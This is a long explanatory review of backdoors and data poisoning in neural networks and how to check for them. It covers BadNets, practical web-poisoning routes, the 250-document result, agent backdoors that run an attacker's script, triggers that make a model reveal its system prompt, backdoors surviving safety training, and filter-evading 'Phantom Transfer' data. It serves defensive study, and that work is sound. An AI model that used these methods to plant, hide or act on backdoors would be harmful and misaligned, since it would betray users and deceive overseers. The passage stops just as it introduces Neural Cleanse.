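# Verifying that a neural network has no backdoor: model scans, poisoning certificates, data provenance and supply-chain security

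## What a backdoor is and what showing its absence would require

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule in a neural network that changes the network's behaviour when a chosen feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the network behaves much like an honestly trained one, so ordinary testing gives the owner no reason to suspect a backdoor. This is a practical problem because many organisations download, rent or adapt networks that somebody else trained, often on more data than anyone could read.

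In the classic example of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They started with a public set of 8,612 American images and added copies of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They labelled those copies "speed limit" and trained the network on the whole collection. It averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean pictures, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then put a Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

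The yellow square is the trigger, and the answer "speed limit" is the target behaviour. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, is 90.3%. Two other stickers did slightly better, with 94.2% for a bomb and 93.7% for a flower. The network with the flower backdoor scored 90.2% on clean images, slightly higher than the network without a backdoor, so a buyer choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the backdoored one.

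Gu and colleagues also gave a formal definition, in which H is the honestly trained network, B is the backdoored one, and T(x) equals 1 when input x carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. First, B must reach the accuracy the user demands on the user's own held-out test images. Second, for every x with T(x) = 1, B must give an answer that the attacker chose and that differs from H's answer. Real attacks meet the second condition only most of the time, which is why an attack success rate is needed. The definition causes problems later because it compares B with H, which the user usually does not have, and because it puts no limit on T, which can be any property of an input.

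### Poisoning, and backdoors that need no poison

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding, changing or removing training data to change what the trained model does. The technique predates their attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, in an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Its taxonomy of attacks classifies poisoning by purpose.

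Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance. An early attack on spam filters fed them spam full of words common in legitimate mail, until the filters began to block real messages. Such damage usually shows up in standard accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few inputs, which the attacker chose in advance. Backdoor poisoning ties a wrong answer to a trigger, which the attacker can later add to any suitable input. The attacker therefore needs some control over both the training data and the inputs the finished model receives.

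*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, treats backdoor poisoning as a special case of targeted poisoning, while the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats the two as separate categories. Separating them is more useful for someone checking a model, because a search for triggers cannot find a targeted attack that has no trigger.

Poisoned examples also differ in whether their labels are false. BadNets is the standard example of a dirty-label attack, which uses false labels, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes. Its added pictures include stop signs labeled "speed limit", which a person looking at them would see. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a hate speech filter. A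 dirty-label attacker inserts the trigger into hateful tweets and labels them harmless, which an inspector may notice. A clean-label attacker inserts the trigger only into tweets that were already harmless, so an inspector has no false labels to find. This attack is harder to pull off because the text already fits its label, so the model relies less on the trigger when learning to classify it correctly.

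An attacker with access to the model itself can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. The trainer in Gu and colleagues' scenario may alter the training settings or set the weights (the learned numbers that determine the network's behaviour) by hand. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, describes a method called BadEdit that directly rewrites a few of a language model's weights. It needed 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, and often came close to a 100% attack success rate with a negligible loss of ordinary performance. An attacker can also tamper with the training code, and NIST's examples include the random number generator and third-party libraries. The hidden behaviour can also be built into the network's architecture, though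 Reese and colleagues consider that easier to catch, since a buyer can compare the design with the published one. None of these methods leaves a bad example in the training set, so even a perfect audit of the data would miss them.

### Who could interfere, and where

Many people can affect a large model, starting with strangers who control the web content used to train it. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose what later downloaders receive from it. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M in this way. That is 40,000 of 400 million items, and in experiments, as few as 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

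Labelling involves annotators and outside services. NIST gives the example of malware classifiers, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures supply the label. An outsider can therefore control a file's content without controlling its label. For chatbots, the labels include human ratings of answers. Reese and colleagues cite an attack that planted a universal trigger by mislabelling around 5% of such ratings.

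Pretraining, the long first run over bulk data, exposes the model to the developer's own staff and to the cloud company that rents out the machines. Insiders already have access, so they don't need to break in. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by manipulating code, which would mean that even a junior employee was able to do it. They note that little is known about the case.

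Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a particular task, gives whoever supplies the new data or is contracted to do the work a chance to insert a backdoor. It can also preserve an existing one. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network that classified American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The same retraining of a network without a backdoor gave 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had weakened but survived the retraining.

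Adapters are small sets of extra weights trained to adjust a large model while most of it stays fixed. The person who publishes an adapter may have no connection to the model's developer. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that backdoors a small model, then transfers the behaviour to a larger one through this kind of lightweight training, with success rates approaching 100%.

Model hubs, the public sites from which users download models, have hosted files that carry malicious code. This is conventional malware, which is a separate hazard from a backdoor because it needs no trigger in the weights. A scanner can detect it without examining what the weights compute. An attacker can also upload a tampered model to a hub under a name similar to a trusted model's. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular hub in 2017 with 39 models, they found 22 linked entries without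 a hash, the short fingerprint that lets a user notice a changed file. Another entry had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments beneath it mentioned this. Even a matching hash does not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker who uploads a backdoored model can publish its hash.

Conventional security helps a good deal at deployment, where the people in a position to interfere are those who run the servers and those who break into them. It helps much less at the start of the chain, because a poisoned web page enters the training data by the same route as every other page. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* observes that existing practice covers many risks to AI data, but that access controls and encryption do not adequately address poisoned training data, and that backdoors in networks need protections of their own.

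### What a checker has to work with

At minimum, a checker has black-box access and can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. That is enough to test a trigger someone has already guessed. White-box access adds the weights, which makes two families of methods possible. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates a suspected backdoor, and weight analysis looks for statistical signs of tampering without running the model.

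A backdoor can leave visible traces in a network's weights. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in one traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. But they found them by comparing the network's responses to clean and triggered images, and a checker who had triggered images would already know about the backdoor. They suggested that checkers without such images look for parts of a network that stay inactive throughout ordinary testing.

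If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known model, the checker can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine the difference. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier. The comparison reveals little when the two models were trained from different random starting points, because their weights would be very different even without a backdoor. The method also depends on the known model being clean.

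TrojAI gave its checkers the model without its training data, reasoning that buyers are usually in that position. A checker who has the data can search it for poisoned examples, but clean-label poison may pass inspection, and a backdoor inserted by editing the weights leaves no trace in the data. The most complete access is to the training run itself, including its code, data and random seeds, which lets a checker test whether the model was produced as stated. But training exactly as stated on poisoned data still produces a backdoored model, and Reese and colleagues warn that even a developer who trains in-house cannot validate every sample drawn from the web.

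### Why a failed search proves little

A checker can show that a model has a backdoor by finding one trigger that works, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible trigger, and the definition doesn't limit what a trigger can be. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases. Testing them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years, and the checker would still not have tested longer phrases, topics or writing styles.

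An input that nearly matches a backdoor's trigger may not activate it. Some TrojAI image models changed their answer only when the right patch appeared on the right class of object, others only when the patch was in the right place or had the right colour. A checker who tried the correct patch in the wrong corner would have seen normal behaviour. Search methods do far better than trial and error, but a failed search shows only that the method found no trigger under its assumptions about size, shape and target. Cryptographers have also constructed backdoors that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can detect.

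Even the presence of a backdoor can be hard to establish. An honestly trained network makes ordinary mistakes and has adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters after training to force an error. Either can look like a backdoor from outside, and Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout TrojAI. Some models also pick up trigger-like weaknesses from their data by accident, which the programme called natural trojans. A working trigger therefore proves that the model has an exploitable weakness, but examining the model alone may not reveal whether somebody planted it.

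### Scoring a detector

A false positive is a clean model that the detector flags, and a false negative is a backdoored model that it passes. Most detectors output a score and flag a model when its score exceeds a threshold the user picks. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but produces more false positives. ROC-AUC summarises performance over all thresholds as the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking.

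TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers very heavily. Teams responded by clipping their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and the programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. But a buyer with a single model needs a threshold, and a good ranking does not provide one. A detector with a good average can also do poorly against some triggers. When the programme's evaluators tested existing detectors on its Android malware classifiers, the best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger, which an attacker is free to use.

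The meaning of a scan result also depends on how common backdoors are. About half of TrojAI's models contained one, which is surely far from the rate on a public hub. In an invented example, a detector scans 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, and catches 90% of the backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of the clean models. It raises 5,085 alarms, of which 90 are genuine, or fewer than one in fifty. For a model that passes, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. That is a useful reduction, but it depends on the 90% detection rate, and such rates are measured on backdoors that the testers knew how to build.

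### Four claims that are easily confused

Statements about a model's safety from backdoors often slide from one of the following claims to another.

| Claim | What would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor found | A search that ended without a working trigger | Triggers outside the search, and any inside it that the search missed |
| No backdoor of a stated type | A proof or exhaustive check over a defined set of triggers and behaviours | Every trigger outside that set |
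| Poisoned data could not have changed this output | A poisoning certificate, which is a proof covering every attack within a stated budget of samples, labels or sources | Larger attacks, other outputs, and edits to weights or code |
| The model came from this data | Records or cryptographic evidence of the training run | Whether the data was clean |

Much of the published evidence supports only the first claim. NIST notes that many defences are empirical, used because they appear to work, and that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs on which modern cryptography often relies. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detection methods found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when tried on models from public repositories, but do not treat this as a guarantee of safety. The last two claims depend on how the model was made, so they can be true of a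 model that nobody has searched for a trigger.

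## Poisoning experiments: how little poison is enough, and what data filters catch

How much an inspection of training data can prove depends on how much poison it would have to find. Earlier experiments on pretraining data measured poison as a share of the dataset, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which would be hard to insert unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the share was the wrong measure, at least for simple backdoors, because 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested.

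### The 250-document experiments

The researchers came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, and the two smallest were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text at random positions. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

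Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 at all four model sizes.

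The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The extra clean text in the larger runs gave no visible protection.

Souly and colleagues then tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into a few batches. A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate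 adjustments to learn the behaviour.

They planted a more realistic backdoor through fine-tuning, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger came after the request. Raising clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. Runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service showed the same pattern.

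The study did not plant complex behaviours or test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In its summary, Anthropic claims the result only for simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

### Where the fixed number holds and where it breaks

Later fine-tuning experiments mostly support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls (instructions that make other software act) in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) got reliable backdoors into adapters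 with 23 poisoned examples on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 on a 7-billion-parameter model. An inspector therefore cannot rely on 250 as a safety limit across settings.

The amount of clean data can also affect a backdoor's strength, even when the number of poisoned examples is fixed. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted behaviour was replying in German to someone called Michael. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, adding clean data weakened the behaviour once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behaviour's highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. At a fixed dataset size, raising the poisoned fraction first strengthened the behaviour and then weakened it. *SilentCall* reports that clean examples teach a model to misbehave only when the trigger is present, and that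 without enough of them the backdoor fires all the time and becomes easy to notice.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with model size.

The most realistic test so far is by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that type commands into a terminal. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They tested two triggers, a string of rare Japanese punctuation marks and any file path containing "anthropic". Such a path could appear in normal use on a machine at that company.

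With poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data, the path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, while the rare string worked on 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The path trigger's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on ordinary benchmarks.

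But 0.1% of this corpus is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as in the 250-document attack. Hu and colleagues also tested 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, and found a success rate above zero in the largest model. That is a much weaker result than the consistent gibberish Souly and colleagues got from a similar amount. A harmful action that has to survive later training may well need more poison than a simple disruption does. None of these pretraining experiments used a model above 13 billion parameters, so applying the fixed number of documents to much larger commercial models is an extrapolation.

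### How an outsider gets data in

Writing 250 documents is easy, but getting them into someone else's training data takes more planning. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it without breaking into any computer systems.

The first is to buy expired domains that an image dataset still lists, as in the earlier LAION-400M example. An attacker buys the domains with the most listed images per dollar. The attacker then controls the images but not their captions, which are fixed in the dataset's index. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have paid for the 0.01% share of LAION-400M, or for the same share of COYO-700M, a larger dataset of the same kind. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M.

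To check whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought some of the domains and logged requests while returning only error messages. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private simulation, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted, instead of its original one, in 60% of cases. They also searched for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

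The second route is to edit Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but training sets use snapshots, and a bad edit stays in a snapshot even if an editor reverts it a minute later. The English Wikipedia's snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within half an hour, and edit it just before. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of articles could have carried a malicious edit into the snapshot, ignoring bans and limits on editing speed. They calculated this from past revision times and made no edits themselves.

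Attackers can also insert poison a third way, through public comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) followed simulated comments through the steps that turn web pages into training text. About 3.4% of the pages in the sample had comments. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language, format and quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives a 0.13% chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the final dataset. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, which could be done with automated posting.

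That estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the text, as some developers do, the gibberish-type poison disappeared, but about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted remained.

### What a matching file hash rules out

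A strict hash check stops the expired-domain attack. The dataset's maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, of each image as first collected, and the downloader recomputes the hashes and discards any file that doesn't match. An attacker who buys the domain later cannot feasibly make a different image with the same hash.

A strict hash check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. Owners had resized, re-encoded or otherwise changed the rest, so a strict check would reject 62% of the surviving images. A "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can craft an image to match it. Hashes also help only if someone checks them, and most of the popular download scripts for two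 older face datasets ignored the published ones. After the researchers alerted maintainers, six datasets began to include SHA-256 hashes.

As with model files, a matching hash shows only that the data hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. Hashes therefore don't help against the Wikipedia attack or poisoned comments, where the official copy already contains the bad text. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day while trusted editors correct it. By their figures, a one-day delay would catch 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

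### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Later training on trusted data may not remove a backdoor that came from uncleaned pretraining data. The best-known evidence is from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models, some triggered by dates, and found that the backdoors could survive standard safety training. Larger models were more likely to keep them. But as Souly and colleagues point out, those backdoors were not introduced through pretraining, which left open whether poison from the web would last as long.

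The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues partly fill that gap. After pretraining, their models went through three rounds of clean training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the path trigger, attack success was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three rounds. It had been low before supervised fine-tuning, which made the backdoor usable by training the model on the chat format in which the researchers tested it.

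Other results are mixed on whether further training on clean data removes the effects of poisoning. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned reasoning models, clean fine-tuning lowered attack success only from 81.0% to 80.0%, and in another test two passes of preference training lowered it from 60.0% to 51.0%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain their German-switching models on clean text, attack success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, with no trigger, and found that fine-tuning removed more of it in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million.

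*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, so no search for suspicious words could find it. A language model must track each token's position to read a sentence correctly, so it already has information about length. The attacker picks a length threshold, collects ordinary texts that exceed it, and labels them with the target answer. In classification tasks, 90 poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 91.4%. A clean model in a comparable test gave the target answer 25% of the time, so not all of the 91.4% is due to the attack.

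In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the deployer's hidden instructions, when the input exceeded a certain length. They then fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

Later training can therefore weaken a backdoor, remove it or leave it nearly intact, and the developer usually cannot tell which. The researchers who measured the survival rates above all knew the trigger.

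### Filters that look for an unusual minority

To catch poison before it does lasting damage, some filters train a first model on the suspect data and examine how it processes each example. One such method is activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018. In the traffic-sign attack described earlier, the network answers "speed limit" both for real speed-limit signs and for stop signs with a yellow square. Activation clustering is based on the idea that the network's internal values may differ between these two groups even though its answer is the same.

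The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the values in its last hidden layer. The defender then groups the examples by label, compresses each example's values to a few dimensions, and splits each group into two clusters. In a group without poison, the split tends to be fairly even and arbitrary. A small, well-separated cluster suggests poison, so the defender inspects or removes it and trains again.

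Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Madry (2018), give each example a score instead. For the examples that share a label, the method works as follows:

1. Record the feature vector f(x), the network's internal values for each example x.
2. Compute the average vector μ and subtract it from every f(x).
3. Stack the centred vectors into a matrix and find its top singular vector v, the direction in which the examples vary most.
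4. Give each example the score ((f(x) − μ) · v)², its squared projection on v.
5. Drop the highest-scoring examples and retrain. The original method drops one and a half times the number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.

In a hypothetical dataset, 190 clean examples lie at 0 along v and 10 poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean example scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25. Dropping the 15 highest-scoring examples removes all 10 poisoned ones and 5 clean ones.

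Step 3 is the weak point because it works only if v points towards the poison. If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, and the poisoned and clean averages lie a distance d apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between them. With 5% poison, that is 0.0475d². With 0.00016%, the share in the largest 250-document experiment, it is about 30,000 times smaller, and ordinary differences between documents would swamp it. Web text also lacks the neat class labels that both methods use to divide the data. The methods suit a labelled dataset with a few per cent of crude poison much better than a pretraining corpus with 250 bad documents.

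An attacker can also try to make poisoned and clean examples produce similar internal values. If that works, clustering can't separate the two groups, and the poisoned examples don't show up as outliers in the projection.

### Tracing a bad answer, and asking a language model to read the data

Influence-based tracing starts from a bad output and looks for the training examples that contributed to it. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted influence functions, an older statistical tool, to estimate how a model's answer would change if it had been trained without one example. The score for a training example z is g(bad)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z). Here g(bad) is the gradient for the bad output, the direction in weight space that most changes the model's error on it, and g(z) is the gradient for z. H describes how sharply the training error curves around the final weights. A high positive score means that training on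 z probably made the bad output more likely, so the defender examines the top-scoring examples first.

The method needs a bad output to start from, so it is better suited to investigating a known backdoor than to showing that none exists. It also takes a lot of compute on a large corpus, and it evaluates examples one at a time. If 250 documents jointly plant a backdoor, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each can look unimportant.

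A more direct method is to have a language model read the data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter alongside one that flags unusual word frequencies. Both caught 100% of examples containing "BadMagick", a conspicuous made-up trigger, and the language model wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. On a subtler dataset about Israeli dishes, which changes a model's behaviour through harmless-looking facts, the word filter caught none of the poisoned examples. The language model caught all of them once the researchers had told it how the attack worked. It also caught all of the examples in two attacks that hide a code in ordinary multiple-choice answers, again with a full description of the attack, which a real defender would rarely have.

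### Harmless-looking data that carries a trait

Draganov and colleagues based their attack on an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) described in *Subliminal Learning*. A language model, the teacher, is told to love owls, for example, and then writes sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, trains on those numbers and sometimes comes to favour owls too, although the data contains no reference to them.

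The effect occurred when teacher and student started from the same base model, but dropped to nearly zero when a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4o. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of training adapters. It also notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the original results on OpenAI's models harder to explain.

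*Phantom Transfer* removes the need for a shared base model. The attackers tell the teacher to be brief and to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and have it answer ordinary requests from a public set of 52,000 instructions. They then delete every answer that matches any of about 100 word patterns linked to the target. Another language model checks each remaining answer three times for any trace of that sentiment, and they delete whatever it flags. What remains looks like a dataset of short answers. In one example, the answer to a question about what an API is reads "A software intermediary."

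Models trained on this data still picked up the preference, even when a Gemma model from Google had written the data and the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The word-frequency filter caught only 4.1% to 5.4% of the poisoned examples, and the language model caught 1.4% to 5.8%, even with a full description of the attack. The attackers had already used the same language model to remove everything it could recognise, which partly explains the low rates, though a real attacker could do the same.

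The table gives results for GPT-4.1 Mini as the student. Each figure is the share of 50 questions about the model's favourite things that it answered by naming the target. Models trained on clean data stayed near zero.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
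| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Language model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did no better than deleting examples at random. Paraphrasing cut the figure by half or more for three of the four targets, so Draganov and colleagues seem too harsh when they describe even the strongest defences as having only marginal effects. But paraphrasing failed for the UK, and nobody could know in advance which targets it would work for.

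The test was also unusually hard for filters that detect poison as a minority of the data. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to compare against. The researchers also applied activation clustering and spectral signatures to features from a separate sentence-encoding model, whereas the original methods use features from the network trained on the suspect data. These versions failed against this attack, but the results don't establish how well the originals would work on a dataset that is, say, 5% poisoned.

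The attack's success depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. This is the opposite of the 250-document result, probably because each example carries only a faint signal and no explicit rule for the model to memorise. The attack works much better on open-ended requests such as "tell me a story" than on questions with one right answer. Its strength also varies unpredictably between models and topics. With Qwen3-14B as the student, the Reagan data produced the preference in 96% of answers and the Catholicism data in 12%. With Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 6% and 38% respectively. All of these tests used fine-tuning on short answers, so they don't show that the method would work in pretraining.

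Draganov and colleagues also made the preference conditional. They mixed 25,000 clean examples with 25,000 in which the requests had a faint pro-Reagan slant and the answers a faint pro-Catholic one. The resulting models mentioned Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan, and the effect survived both paraphrasing and the informed language-model filter. The trigger was imprecise, since questions about the United States had the same effect, but more weakly. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger, worked much worse.

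### What a clean inspection is worth

Reading a random sample of a pretraining corpus is very unlikely to reveal a small attack. If the 260 billion tokens in the largest 250-document experiment were split into documents of 1,000 tokens each, the corpus would contain 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read about 720,000 for an even chance.

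An automated filter can check every document, but how much protection its detection rate gives depends on the amount of poison. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor and 250 were enough. A filter that catches 60% of 250 poisoned documents would therefore prevent the backdoor by leaving only 100, while one that catches 90% of 2,500 would still leave enough to plant it. Without a limit on how much an attacker could have inserted, even an excellent filter cannot show that the poison it missed is harmless. Poisoning certificates start by assuming such a limit.

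Inspection is most useful when the poison has to display the behaviour it teaches. A length trigger is invisible in a document, but examples that teach a model to reveal its system prompt contain answers that do so, and an inspector can search for those answers. An inspector can search for gibberish too. The download command in the agent attack is harder to spot because real installation guides use similar commands, and Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary technical prose worked better in most settings than imitation chat logs. With *Phantom Transfer*, the individual examples may contain nothing recognisable, so it is more useful to check who produced the dataset and with what instructions.

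## Blind detection contests: the TrojAI programme

A buyer who has no training data to inspect must look for a backdoor in the model itself. The TrojAI programme tested how well software can do that. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. Four teams built detectors. Separate teams from NIST, Johns Hopkins University and other institutions built the models and ran the tests.

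### How the tests worked

The programme ran in rounds, most devoted to one kind of model. For each round, the evaluators trained a collection of models, planted backdoors in about half, and usually divided the collection into three sets. They published the training set and said which of its models had backdoors, so teams could develop their detectors. They kept the test set on NIST's computers and used it to score detectors for a public leaderboard. A holdout set, also secret, let them check whether a team had tuned its detector too closely to the test set.

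Teams submitted their detectors as containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. NIST ran each container on a machine without network access and sent back the score. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models across all rounds. Some were networks of a few layers that classified PDF files as malware or harmless, while the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Others classified traffic signs, found objects in pictures, judged the sentiment of a text or steered a simulated agent around lava.

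The evaluators made the backdoors more varied over time. A single model could contain up to four triggers. Some image triggers were coloured polygons, and others were filters that changed the colour of the whole picture. A search for a small patch is badly suited to finding these filters. In one object-detection example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but find all the others.

Blind testing provides stronger evidence than a detector's developers can produce alone. Developers usually choose the attacks, train the models and decide when to stop adjusting the detector, so it will look good if it happens to suit those choices. One TrojAI team trained a classifier on weight gradients, which show how a model's weights would change in response to inputs carrying a possible trigger. The classifier had an ROC-AUC of 0.90 in an image round and 0.91 in a PDF malware round. Those results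 alone would have looked respectable in a paper, but in the object-detection round that followed, it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

The evaluators did not send the test models to the teams, because a person could have studied a model's outputs and worked out the trigger by hand. The score would then have been a poor measure of automatic detection.

The teams still had a lot of help. They could submit a detector about every 12 hours, see its score and improve it by trial and error. The hidden models came from the same production process as the published ones, which gave teams hundreds of labelled examples of the attack. A real buyer rarely has that many. Later rounds offered less help, and some provided only one clean and one backdoored model.

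### Searching for the trigger

An early and influential method of trigger inversion is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It relies on the idea that a backdoor gives the network a shortcut. Making a network see a "speed limit" sign in every picture normally takes a large change to the picture, but in a network with the yellow-square backdoor, a small square is enough. The checker needs the weights and a good supply of clean images, and works as follows:

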